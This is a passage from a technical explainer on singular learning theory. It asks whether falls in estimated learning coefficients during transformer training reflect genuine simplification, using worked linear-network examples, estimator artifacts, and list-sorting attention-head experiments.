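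One can check this against a known formula. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, and Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out its learning coefficient in 2005 for every combination of sizes, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list the cases. Let the network have M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, and let r now be the rank of the correct map from inputs to outputs. If M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N, and if the sum M + H + N + r is even, then

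λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8

If the sum is odd, the formula has an extra 1/8, and the multiplicity m is 2 instead of 1. For M = H = N = 2 and r = 0, the formula gives 2 − 4/8 = 3/2, which is correct.

Both channel examples fall under another case, M + r > N + H, where λ = (HN − Hr + Mr)/2. This formula gives λ = 1/2 for one dead channel with 64 inputs and λ = 32 for two channels that supply a nonzero signal.

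The formula gives the lowest LLC of any weights that compute the correct function. For the zero function, setting both A and B to zero reaches this minimum, because scaling down any other solution keeps the product at zero, and so every neighborhood of that point contains scaled copies of all the other solutions. The formula also depends on r, the rank of the true map. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that the same network's complexity therefore depends on a quantity that a statistician usually doesn't know in advance.

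The table compares exact values with the effective-dimension count. The function stays the same in every row.

| Inputs-hidden-outputs | Function | What collapses | LLC before | LLC after | Exact fall | Fall by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-1-1 | Zero | The gain, with u = 0 at the start | 32 | 1/2 | 31.5 | 32 |
| 64-2-1 | Not zero | One of two channels | 32 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 2-2-2 | Zero | All of A, with B = 0 | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
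| 2-2-2 | Rank 1 | The unused direction in A and B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 64-64-64 | Zero | All of A, with B = 0 | 2,048 | 1,536 | 512 | 2,048 |

The count is too high because it treats the first matrix as fixed, when its weights can also move. The weights behind a vanished singular value are free only if that singular value stays at zero, which adds a constraint.

How much this matters depends on the size of the collapse. Suppose a network has n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, with B = 0, and A loses q of its n singular values. The count gives a fall in the LLC of qn/2. The exact fall is q(n − q)/2 for q up to n/2 and stays at n²/8 for larger q. For n = 64, losing one singular value lowers the LLC by 31.5, compared with 32 by the count. Losing 32 lowers it by 512, compared with 1,024 by the count, and losing the other 32 lowers it no further. The count is a good approximation for a small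 collapse in a wide layer whose role no other part of the network can fill, but a poor one when most of the layer collapses.

### When a collapse lowers the exact LLC

In all these examples, a collapse lowers the LLC if it removes more independent constraints than it adds. Before the collapse, the loss must have constrained the freed weights, with no live part of the network able to compensate for changes in them. The freed weights must also outnumber the new requirements that other weights stay at zero. In the two-channel network, the collapse doesn't lower the LLC because the live channel can compensate. In the 2-2-2 network that computes a rank-1 function, the collapse removes one constraint and adds another, so λ doesn't change.

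By this standard, the most visible collapse in the regression model, in the unembedding, probably did not lower the exact LLC much by itself. The prediction is a single number, so the unembedding projects the stream onto one direction, whether that direction has five nonzero coordinates or 64. For each coordinate, the product vᵢgᵢ must have one particular value, and this constraint adds 1/2 to the LLC whether the value is zero or not. If vᵢ and gᵢ are both zero, the multiplicity m rises but the LLC does not change, although the higher m can still affect an estimate made at a finite tolerance.

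The weights that write into the dropped coordinates don't clearly change this. The last MLP writes 64 hidden values into 64 coordinates, and the unembedding computes one output from them. Without the normalization, this is a linear 64-64-1 network. Its lowest possible LLC for any nonzero function is 32, which it already has before any coordinate is dropped. With the normalization, a coordinate with zero gain still enters the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which rescale all the others, so the weights that write into it are never completely free to vary.

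The collapse before the first attention layer could lower the learning coefficient more, since each dead gain there stops 192 weights from having any effect. But the stream at that point contains only token and positional embeddings, which span at most 5 + 16 = 21 of the 64 dimensions, so most coordinates carry information that others also carry. In general, 43 of the 64 gains could vanish before the attention layer lost access to any of those 21 dimensions. Until then, the layer resembles the two-channel network, in which the live part can compensate.

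Collapse of the embeddings themselves would directly reduce the 21 dimensions. If the token embedding lost one direction completely, the effective-dimension count would give a decrease of 192/2 = 96 from the first attention layer alone, more than the whole observed fall of 56.4. The actual collapse was partial and began before the fall, and it is uncertain how well the estimate's absolute scale matches the exact LLC. Still, the comparison shows that adding up the freed weights can't be expected to give the observed fall.

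The conjecture could still be true. A real transformer has nonlinear layers, and several components take input from the same stream, so a zero gain could remove constraints that don't exist in a linear network. Deeper in the model, the stream is also no longer confined to 21 dimensions. But many zero gains alone do not establish that the exact LLC fell.

### Zero and nearly zero

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires the collapsing weights to become exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data. In the one-channel example with a correct output of zero, a gain of 0.01 still leaves the exact LLC at 32, because every weight in u has to stay at zero, though a sampled estimate may fall before the gain reaches zero. The researchers expect that weights below some threshold act as if they were zero, but they don't know the threshold. Attention has the same problem because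 a softmax never gives a position a share of exactly zero, and they don't know whether any head gives a token a share small enough to act as zero.

Farrugia-Roberts, a member of the team, had already studied this gap between exact and approximate redundancy in a simpler setting. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) considers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Removing a unit leaves the function unchanged if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero and any constant it contributed is added to the output bias. One can also merge two units whose incoming weights and biases are identical, or identical with opposite signs. The weights that allow exact removal or merging have zero volume in the space of all weights. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines a *proximate rank*, the smallest number of units needed after moving each weight by at most ε. A network with a low proximate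 rank is close to one that can be compressed without loss, so it is approximately compressible.

The reverse doesn't hold, since a network may be compressible in practice without being near any such point. Deciding whether the proximate rank is below a given bound is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every network, although typical cases may be easy. Farrugia-Roberts doesn't settle how often training ends near exactly compressible weights. In the regression model, the shrunken gains in the final layer are a direct sign that the model came close to a setting with dead coordinates.

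More recent work has looked for dead directions in large pretrained transformers. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) proves that even when no gain is zero, the output of a layer normalization never varies along one direction, given by the reciprocals of the gains, 1/gᵢ. This is because subtracting the mean makes the coordinates sum to zero before the gains multiply them. Some dead directions are therefore present from the start, so finding one isn't necessarily evidence of a change during training.

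In all five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, Shirodkar and Narayanan found that training had added other directions in which the input to the attention layers was very weak. In the first block of the smallest model, the mean squared input along the weakest direction was 0.00196, compared with 2.40 along the direction given by the gains. The input along such weak directions is small but not zero, so the question about the small gains in the regression model applies here too.

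They also don't require collapsed gains. Over the training of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the dead direction of the final layer normalization stayed close to the direction in which all coordinates are equal, with a cosine of 0.991 at the end. If many gains had shrunk to near zero while the rest kept their size, the two directions would have moved far apart. They did move far apart in three vision transformers, with cosines of 0.56, 0.045 and 0.007, which requires gains of very different sizes or mixed signs. So not every transformer goes through the collapse seen in the regression model's final layer.

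Compression can test for simplification without a rule for when a weight counts as zero. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, there is a code for the data whose extra length grows like λ·log n, where n is the number of examples. In Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that checkpoints with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. If the regression model became simpler between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it should be possible to round its weights more coarsely at the later step for the same rise in loss.

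Even if collapse lowers the LLC, it may not account for the whole fall. Hoogland and colleagues say they may have missed other causes. They observed the collapse and the fall in the same period of training, but report no experiment in which they prevented one to see how the other changed. One simple test would be to retrain the regression model with every gain fixed at 1. If the LLC estimate still fell by a similar amount, the collapsing gains could not be the main cause. A result with no fall would support the conjecture, although fixing the gains might also change what the model learns. A more limited test would be to set the smallest gains in a late checkpoint to zero, confirm that the loss stays the same, and estimate the LLC again.

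## When the estimate can fall without the model becoming simpler

Gains that shrink but never reach zero can lower the estimate without changing the exact LLC. This happens because the sampler's pull toward the checkpoint makes the estimate depend on curvature. The estimate also depends on the checkpoint's distance from a minimum, the scale of the weights and chance. Hoogland and colleagues checked for several of these effects. Chance is unlikely to explain the long fall in the regression model's estimate, but curvature remains a serious possible explanation.

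### Flatter weights

Take a single weight with loss a·w² and a checkpoint at w = 0. The exact LLC is 1/2 for any positive a. The sampler draws w from a distribution proportional to

exp( −(nβa + γ/2)·w² )

This is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2nβa + γ). The average of a·w² is therefore a/(2nβa + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ)

The estimate therefore depends on how nβa compares with γ. For the language model, nβ was 21.7 and γ was 100. For the regression model, the listed sampler settings imply that nβ and γ were both about 67. The rule nβ = m/log m would give nβ = 148, but the table uses 67.

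| a | Exact LLC | Estimate, language model settings | Estimate, regression model settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

If the loss is quadratic in many weights, their contributions add up. Writing hᵢ for the curvature in direction i (which is 2a in the example), the estimate is half the sum of

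hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/(nβ))

The sum is David MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure of complexity. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), it counts the directions that the data determine, because each term is close to 1 when the curvature is far above the threshold γ/(nβ) and close to 0 when it is far below. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the sum cannot exceed the rank of the Hessian, which counts every curved direction equally. The threshold is 4.6 with the language model's settings and 1 with the regression model's. When a direction's curvature falls from well above the threshold to well below it, the direction drops out of the estimate but still contributes 1/2 to the exact LLC.

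This could have happened in the regression model's final layer. Each coordinate's product of unembedding weight and gain, vᵢgᵢ, adds 1/2 to the exact LLC whether it is large or small. Suppose the normalized coordinates vary independently with variance 1. The loss then grows with coefficient a = vᵢ² + gᵢ² in the direction that changes the product fastest. The coordinate contributes 0.4 to the estimate when vᵢ and gᵢ are both 1, but less than 0.05 when both have shrunk to 0.1. If the weights of all 64 coordinates shrank this way, the estimate would fall by more than 22 while their exact contribution stayed at 32.

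No coordinate can contribute more than 1/2, so in this simplified picture the final layer could account for at most 32 of the observed fall of 56.4. But small gains in earlier layers flatten the loss in many more weights. Each gain before an attention layer scales the effect of 192 weights, and reducing it from 1 to 0.1 divides their coefficients by a hundred. How much this lowers the estimate depends on how curved the loss was in those weights to begin with. Most of the model's weights must have been far below the threshold all along, because all 51,717 of them together had added only 170 to the estimate before it began to fall. Even so, the change in curvature alone could plausibly have produced the whole fall.

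Repeating the estimates with a weaker spring (a smaller γ) would help test whether flattening caused the fall. A weaker spring lowers the threshold, so a fall caused by flattening should become smaller. With the regression model's settings, a drop in a from 1 to 0.01 lowers the estimate by 0.32. If γ were a hundred times smaller, the same drop would lower it by only 0.16. Hoogland and colleagues varied the step size, temperature and spring strength, but the results they show are for the final checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether the fall depends on γ.

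Another test would remove the gains as separate weights. Urdshals and colleagues did this to the Pythia models before analyzing them, by multiplying each gain into the matrix that follows it, which doesn't change the function the network computes. If researchers did the same to every checkpoint of the regression model and the estimate then fell far less, much of the original fall would be due to how the network stores its gains.

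### Rescaled weights

Rescaling a network's weights can lower the estimate without changing the function the network computes. *From Global to Local* lists several changes to the weights that leave a network's outputs the same. One of them involves layer normalization, which cancels any common factor in its input. In a transformer of the kind studied here, doubling the embeddings and every other weight that writes into the residual stream therefore leaves the predictions the same.

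The doubled weights are less sensitive, however. Moving one of them by 0.1 now has the effect that moving it by 0.05 had before, so the coefficient a is a quarter of its old value. If a was 1, the contribution to the estimate falls from 0.333 to 0.167 with the regression model's settings, while the exact LLC stays the same. The estimate falls because the sampler adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight.

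Urdshals and colleagues found signs of this problem when they added random noise to the weights of Pythia models. When the noise was proportional to each weight, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates generally tolerated less of it, as expected. When the noise was the same size for all weights, the relationship was more complicated, probably because the size of the weights changed during training.

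Hoogland and colleagues plotted the total weight norm alongside the LLC estimate. The total can't show whether the estimate fell without the model becoming simpler, because it combines weights whose growth flattens the loss with weights, such as the gains, whose shrinkage flattens it. It would be more informative to take only the weights that write into the residual stream and compare their norms at steps 40,000 and 320,000.

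### What the Hessian comparison excludes

The regression model's curvature, measured by the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, began to fall about 20,000 steps before the LLC estimate did. It started rising again about 200,000 steps before the estimate stopped falling. These measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

This rules out the steepest curvature as the whole explanation, but the formula shows why flatter directions could still matter. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so a few steep directions dominate it. Changes in those directions barely affect the estimate, because each already contributes nearly 1/2. With a threshold of 1, raising one direction's curvature from 100 to 150 adds 50 to the trace and less than 0.002 to the estimate. If ten other directions also flatten from 1 to 0.1, the trace loses 9 and the estimate loses about 2. Overall, the trace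 rises by 41 while the estimate falls by about 2, even though the exact LLC does not change in a purely quadratic loss.

A better comparison would use all the eigenvalues. The regression model's Hessian has about 2.7 billion entries, which is manageable for a few checkpoints. Researchers could put the eigenvalues into the formula above and see how much of the fall it reproduces. The rest would have to come from something other than quadratic curvature, such as a direction that had become quartic.

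In the regression run, the steepest curvature began rising 130,000 steps before the learning rate peaked at step 250,000. If the rising rate had driven the network into flatter regions, that curvature should have kept falling until the peak. The rate could still have affected the flatter directions. A run with a constant rate would test the rate's effect directly.

### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

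If the checkpoint lies on a slope, some of the sampled weights have a lower loss than the checkpoint, which pulls the estimate down.

A small slope in the loss can be enough to reduce the estimate to zero. Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is w² + 0.15w. The minimum is only 0.075 away, and the loss there is only 0.0056 lower. With the regression model's settings, the estimate would be 0.333 at the minimum but exactly zero at this checkpoint.

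Hoogland and colleagues plotted the running estimate against the number of sampling steps to look for chains that had escaped to regions of lower loss. When a chain escapes, the estimate keeps falling. A stronger spring prevents this, but it also raises the threshold γ/(nβ) and makes the estimate more sensitive to curvature, so their rule of thumb was to use the weakest spring that prevented escapes. A chain that moves only slightly downhill would still be hard to notice in these plots.

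For the regression model, one can roughly bound the error caused by chains moving to weights with lower loss. A chain that finds weights with a loss lower by δ reduces the estimate by about nβ·δ. After step 40,000, training lowered the loss by a further 0.149. If chains started at that step had found all of this improvement, the estimate would have been about 10 too low. By step 320,000, only 0.029 of improvement remained, enough to make the estimate about 2 too low. The error should therefore have shrunk over the course of the fall, which would make the estimate rise. This isn't a strict bound, since there may be nearby weights with a lower loss that training never reached. But to produce the fall of 44.1 in LR4, the chains would have had to find an extra loss reduction of about 0.66, more than four times the total reduction from training after step 40,000.

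A high learning rate can have a similar effect, because large steps keep the weights from settling near a minimum of the loss. The extra loss lowers the estimate until the learning rate falls and the weights settle. This may explain part of the small rise in LR5, where the loss fell by 0.029 as the learning rate declined. If all of that drop came from settling, it would account for about 1.9 of the 3.56 rise in the estimate.

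This error could much more easily account for the language model's fall. At nβ = 21.7, a fall of 1.57 in the estimate corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.072, and the model's loss still had 0.92 left to fall after step 6,500. To produce this fall, the chains would need to slide only slightly further downhill at step 8,500 than at step 6,500. The bump in the loss curve just after the fall may mark a point where new downhill directions were opening up.

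Estimates are stable even this far from a minimum, which is somewhat surprising. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different loss function, one for which the current weights are at a critical point, but they leave the question open. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a partial explanation for models of sequences such as text. They break the data distribution into patterns of different strengths, which they call modes, and prove under certain assumptions that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. In practice, the estimator measures the complexity of the model on a simplified version of the data, without the weakest patterns. A checkpoint can be close to a minimum for the simplified data while the model is still learning the rest.

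On this account, the inverse temperature determines how fine a pattern can affect the estimate. This is a reason to compare checkpoints only at the same temperature, as Hoogland and colleagues did. It also means that the estimate could fall because the model handles common patterns more simply, even while its handling of rare ones becomes more complex.

### Noise in repeated estimates

Repeated estimates for the regression model had an average standard deviation of 4.2, so the difference between two single estimates has a standard deviation of about 5.9 if their errors are independent. The fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about twice that, and the fall of 44.1 in LR4 is more than seven times as large. The curve also includes more than 50 estimates over the 280,000 steps of the descent, because the team saved a checkpoint at least every 5,000 steps. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall of this size,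 especially as it appeared in all five training runs.

Using the same batches and noise at every checkpoint makes changes easier to see, because subtracting one estimate from another cancels the errors they share, but it doesn't make either estimate more accurate. If the noise happens to push the weights in an unrepresentative direction, it does so at every checkpoint, and the resulting error can drift smoothly as the network changes. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence by itself. The curve with varied seeds is a more useful check, and it differed noticeably from the fixed-seed curve only toward the end of training.

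The figure of 4.2 doesn't apply to the language model, which has 65 times as many weights and different sampler settings. For that model, the evidence is that the estimate fell at the same point in all five training runs. If the estimate had been equally likely to rise or fall there, all four repeats would have matched the first run's fall about one time in 16. That probably understates the evidence, since the estimate was otherwise rising. The fall was also visible in the repeats even though they used fewer chains, which should have made their estimates noisier.

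The fall of 1.57 is therefore probably a real feature of the estimates. It is much less certain that the exact LLC also falls, because an error caused by curvature or by sliding downhill would recur in repeated training runs. Estimating the LLC many more times at steps 6,500 and 8,500, with fresh seeds and several spring strengths, would help to distinguish a real fall from such an error.

### Checks on the loss and the batches

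The theory behind the LLC assumes that the loss is a negative log likelihood over independent observations. The training loss does not meet this condition because each sequence supplies several predictions with overlapping contexts. In the regression task, for instance, the context for predicting the third answer is also part of the context for predicting the fourth.

Hoogland and colleagues therefore tried a version in which they drew a context length at random and scored only the prediction at that length. The two losses are the same with unlimited data but differ on a finite sample. On a selection of the regression model's checkpoints, both versions put the LLC estimates in the same order and gave nearly identical values, except at the final checkpoint, where the usual estimate was higher. Overlapping contexts therefore probably did not cause the fall, but the higher final estimate casts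 some doubt on the small rise in LR5.

The sampler's batch size also had a negligible effect among the sizes tested, whether the team computed the loss on the batch that supplied the gradient or on a fresh one. Estimates settled to a constant value as the pool of data used for the batches grew. None of these checks changes how flat the loss is or how strongly the spring pulls, so they can't rule out curvature as the cause of a fall.

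### How far to trust the order of estimates

Wang and colleagues have more confidence in the order of LLC estimates than in their values. If the estimator is wrong by a similar amount everywhere, the order stays the same. But curvature and scale can change from one checkpoint to the next, so the errors they cause can change the order. In the example above, two networks with the same exact LLC but different gains would get clearly different estimates, and the error could not be detected from their order.

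*From Global to Local* used deep linear networks with known LLCs to count how many pairs of estimates came out in the right order. In the larger networks, samplers that adapt the step size for each weight preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, the method that Hoogland and colleagues used. If the step size is too large, plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning. For a single attention head in a four-layer transformer, the best adaptive sampler gave consistent estimates over training, but plain SGLD did not.

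They also compared different weight settings that compute the same function. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical settings but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, where the exact LLC is lowest. If this holds for transformers, plain SGLD would exaggerate a real fall in the LLC as training moved toward more degenerate weights.

The benchmark used γ = 1 and an nβ of about 72,000, so its threshold γ/(nβ) was about 0.000014. The thresholds in the two transformers were 1 and 4.6, roughly 70,000 and 330,000 times higher. The good results on deep linear networks therefore show that the estimator can work when the spring is very weak compared with the loss, but they give little reason to trust it at the settings where the transformers' estimates fell.

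Low absolute values are evidence of the same problem. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of weights, and they call such values unrealistic. They also found that changing the temperature changes the estimates, though in theory it shouldn't. They compare checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, assuming that this effect is similar throughout training.

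Their compression results support that assumption for rising estimates. Over long ranges of checkpoints, the LLC estimate explained at least 98 percent of the variation in how many distinct values the weights needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. But except in the smallest models, the estimate rose smoothly over the checkpoints they studied, so the results provide little evidence about long falls.

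Compression also can't fully separate a lower LLC from a flatter loss. When the loss is flat in a weight, rounding that weight coarsely changes the loss little, for the same reason that the sampler's noise does. If a weight's coefficient a drops from 1 to 0.01, the range of values that keeps the loss within a given tolerance becomes ten times wider, so specifying the weight takes about 3.3 fewer bits. This saving is the same at every tolerance, whereas the saving from a lower LLC grows as the tolerance shrinks. To distinguish the two in the regression model, researchers would have to compress its checkpoints at several tolerances and check whether the later checkpoints save more bits relative to the earlier ones as the tolerance shrinks.

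## Simplification when attention heads divide the work

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with two attention heads only to sort short lists, which made it simple enough to see what the heads were doing while its LLC estimate fell. At first, both heads worked on many of the same numbers. The estimate then fell as the heads divided the numbers between them, and the researchers regard the divided solution as simpler. But the estimate also fell slightly in a model with only one head, so dividing the work can't be the only cause.

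### How the model sorts

The model has one attention layer and no MLP. Its input is ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order, then a separator, then the same numbers in ascending order. The loss includes only the predictions from the separator onwards. Callum McDougall set this model as a puzzle in 2023 and worked out how the trained version sorts.

With so few parts, two tables describe most of what a head does. Each has a row and a column for every one of the 52 tokens (51 numbers and the separator). The query-key circuit gives the score with which one token attends to another:

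W_E · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · W_Eᵀ

The output-value circuit gives the effect of attending to a token on the score of each possible next token:

W_E · W_V · W_O · W_U

Here W_E is the embedding, W_U is the unembedding, and the other four matrices are the head's query, key, value and output weights.

Suppose the list is 8, 3, 5 and the model has just read the 3 in the sorted half. In the query-key circuit, the row for 3 has its highest values at the numbers just above 3, so the head attends more to 5 than to 8. The output-value circuit has high values on its diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's score as the next token, in this case 5. Repeating this at each position produces the sorted list.

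Numbers that are close together are harder to separate. Suppose the attention scores in a row fall by s for each step up the number line. The softmax then gives the smaller of two candidates e^(sδ) times as much attention as the larger, where δ is the gap between them. With s = 0.5, a gap of 5 gives a ratio of about 12, but a gap of 1 gives only about 1.6. Closer numbers therefore need a steeper slope. A head that covers the whole range has to spread the decline over up to 50 numbers, while a head that covers a short block can make its scores fall steeply there.

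Urdshals and Urdshals propose that this need for steep slopes determines how finely the heads divide the range. In support, they found that models trained on lists with larger gaps had larger blocks. The average gap multiplied by the average slope stayed about the same while the average gap varied roughly tenfold.

### From overlapping ranges to separate ones

In about the first hundred steps, the model learned to sort, and its LLC estimate rose quickly. The loss and the estimate then levelled off. At this point both heads were copying numbers, and their ranges overlapped. From around step 1,000, the heads separated until each covered its own blocks of neighboring numbers. The estimate fell moderately during this stage, and the loss on ordinary lists also fell. The estimate and the loss then stayed about the same until the end of training.

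The researchers chose these stages partly by eye, from the patterns in the two circuits. Under the method of Hoogland and colleagues, which relies on the LLC curve alone, the period of overlap would not count as a separate stage. An earlier post on the same experiments, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, gives a numerical measure of the overlap between two heads' circuits A and B:

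1 − Σ|Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ| / Σ(|Aᵢⱼ| + |Bᵢⱼ|)

The overlap between the circuits equals one if they are identical and zero if they have no nonzero entries in common. It was greatest when the LLC estimate peaked, and then both fell together. The post says it is intuitive to attribute the fall in the LLC estimate to the attention heads dividing the work, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

A split wouldn't necessarily lower the exact LLC. In the two-channel linear network described earlier, the LLC was the same whether one channel or both supplied the signal. The list-sorter isn't linear, and a split could free some of its weights. For example, if a head copies nothing above 30, its attention scores among those numbers no longer matter. But its copying of those numbers is then constrained to stay at zero. Urdshals and Urdshals don't calculate the exact LLC of either arrangement, so the claim that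 the split is simpler rests on sampled estimates.

Heads can also overlap first and separate later without becoming simpler. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a model that has to find the one token carrying a signal among tokens of pure noise. All the heads first align with the average direction of the signal, in a time that does not depend on the number of dimensions, D. They separate later, after a time that grows like log D, and align with further directions. The separation lets the heads pick up parts of the signal they had missed, and the derivation does not rely on simplicity.

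Heads with different attention patterns also do not always divide the work usefully. Using the same kind of model, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found in *Attention Head Specialization* that with few training examples and weak regularization, heads can differ merely because they fit chance features of the training data. This probably did not happen in the list-sorter, because its training and validation losses showed no difference.

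### Lists with closer numbers

Once sorted, the ordinary training lists have an average gap of 4.7 between neighboring numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a model on lists with an average gap of only 2.2. This model began the same way, but its heads divided the range into more blocks. As the blocks that head 1 covered kept shrinking, the LLC estimate kept falling and the error on ordinary lists rose.

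The estimate reached its minimum when head 1's blocks could not shrink any further. The diagonal of head 1's output-value circuit then turned negative across the whole range, so attending to a number lowered that number's score. Head 2 now copied every number. McDougall and colleagues had found heads like head 1 in GPT-2 and called their behavior copy suppression.

The head that suppresses correct answers made the model slightly more confident. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average over the dataset, a procedure known as mean ablation, the model still sorted just as accurately, but its loss rose slightly and its predictions became less certain. In GPT-2, by contrast, copy suppression seems to reduce overconfidence.

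The rising error on ordinary lists resembles the regression model's worsening performance on unusually large inputs. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the list-sorter had likewise found a simpler solution more specialized to its training data. They also note that the list-sorter's final LLC estimate was much lower than that of the model trained on ordinary lists.

That comparison is less clear than the fall within each run, because the researchers measured each model on its own kind of list, and the LLC depends on the data. For the model trained on closer numbers, they also used a weaker pull toward the trained weights (γ = 32 instead of 56). That alone should have raised its estimate, so it can't explain why the estimate was lower.

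The average gap alone does not determine which solution a model reaches. Lists of 20 numbers from the same range have an average gap of 2.5, and a model trained on them kept its range divided. In another set of experiments, the average gap stayed close to 5 while its variance changed:

| Variance of the gap | Solution at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 3.9 to 6.8 | One head does nearly all the sorting |
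| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies and the other suppresses copies |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the range |

The boundary between 10.5 and 10.8 should be treated as approximate, because the researchers did not systematically check how the results vary with the random seed and expect the boundaries to depend on the strength of weight decay.

These results suggest that dividing the range is simpler than having two heads overlap, but it may not be the simplest way to sort, since one head can sort perfectly. When the gaps vary little, a second head helps little, and weight decay shrinks it. Further training of the divided solution on lists with closer numbers led to copy suppression, but training on ordinary lists did not reverse the change.

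### Runs with one thing changed

Urdshals and Urdshals removed parts of the set-up or altered the data to find out what the fall in estimated complexity depends on. Their second measure of complexity, the circuit rank in the table, is the sum of the ranks of all the query-key and output-value circuits.

| Run | Did the heads divide the range? | Circuit rank | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, ordinary lists | Yes | Fell | Fell |
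| No weight decay | Yes, less cleanly | Did not fall | Fell a lot, between steps 1,985 and 10,066 |
| No layer normalization | Yes, late in training | Fell steeply by step 348 | Fell, from about step 27,000 to 60,000 |
| Neither of these | Partly, for numbers below about 20 | Did not fall | Fell, from about step 400 to 10,000 |
| One head | Impossible | Fell | Fell slightly |
| Noisy lists | No | Fell | Did not fall |

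The fall in estimated complexity doesn't require weight decay, and the run without it reached the lowest loss of any model the researchers trained. In an earlier post, they caution that the Adam optimizer still has some regularizing effect, so something other than the data may have favored simpler weights.

The estimate also fell in models with no layer normalization, so collapsing gains can't explain the fall in these runs. They could still be the main cause of the long fall in the regression model, which does a different task and has more kinds of layers.

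Models with more heads did not divide the numbers evenly among them. In a three-head model, the heads' ranges overlapped less as the complexity estimate fell. One head later switched to copy suppression, without a corresponding change in the estimate. A four-head model also specialized as its estimate fell. But around step 150,000, the estimate fell slightly again as this specialization reversed, with one head taking over the entire range and the others making small adjustments.

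The one-head model's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that dividing the work lowers the LLC. The model sorted perfectly by about step 100, but around step 1,000 its estimated LLC fell slightly while its accuracy stayed the same. Regular stripes formed in its output-value circuit at about that time. The earlier post suggests that the stripes are a tidier pattern reflecting a symmetry of the task, since sorting depends only on the differences between numbers. If so, part of the fall in the two-head model might also come from tidier circuits rather than from the split between heads.

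The estimated complexity fell less in the model with one head, so dividing the work between heads may have had its own effect. But the two models also differ in size and sampler settings, so comparing their falls does not measure that effect. Across all the runs, the size of the fall did not correspond to how strongly the heads had specialized.

The results on noisy lists seem to support the idea that the split between heads causes the fall in estimated complexity. The researchers made these lists by swapping neighboring numbers in the sorted half with a probability of 40 percent divided by the difference between them. Numbers 1 apart were swapped 40 percent of the time, and numbers 5 apart 8 percent. With these lists, the heads did not divide the range, and the estimate did not fall.

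However, noise also limits how confident the model can be, and confidence affects the complexity estimate by changing the curvature of the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its curvature with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p). At a loss of 0.1, p is about 0.90 and the curvature is about 0.086. At a loss of 0.03, p is about 0.97 and the curvature is about 0.029. For a confident model, halving the loss roughly halves the curvature.

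At the end of training on ordinary lists, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.04 in the most common cases. More confident predictions could therefore have flattened the loss and lowered the complexity estimate without the model becoming simpler. This could explain why the estimate fell in both the one-head and two-head models, but not on noisy lists, where the right answer stays uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that greater confidence isn't the whole explanation. When the model had to sort numbers from a range of about 200, the loss fell a little further late in training, but the LLC estimate did not. A better test would compare one-head and two-head checkpoints with the same loss, using the same sampler settings. If only the two-head estimate fell between matched checkpoints, greater confidence could not explain the difference.

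### Why circuit rank is a poorer measure

Each head has 48 internal dimensions, so neither of its two circuits can have a rank above 48. The two-head model has four circuits, and its circuit rank starts at 4 × 48 = 192. A lower rank means fewer independent patterns make up the tables, so the model seems simpler.

In the run without layer normalization, however, the rank fell sharply between steps 71 and 348, when the model was sorting only 20 percent of its test cases correctly. The circuits had formed a very regular pattern that was useless for sorting. The LLC estimate peaked at about step 27,000, then fell as the heads divided the range and the model sorted much better. Rank describes the circuits without reference to the loss, so a simple circuit has a low rank even if it is useless.

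The rank can also fail to reflect an important change in the model. Without weight decay, it did not fall when the heads split the range. In these experiments, the rank seems to have responded more to weight decay than to how the model sorted.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, explain why weight decay has this effect. The query-key circuit contains a product of two matrices, and weight decay penalizes the squared size of each. Suppose one singular value of the product, s, comes from multiplying two weights a and b. For a given s, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when a and b are the same size, where it equals 2|s|. This penalty pushes a small s toward zero as strongly as a large one, whereas the push from a penalty on s² weakens as s shrinks. Weight decay can therefore reduce a weak singular value all the way to zero, and each value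 that reaches zero lowers the rank by one.

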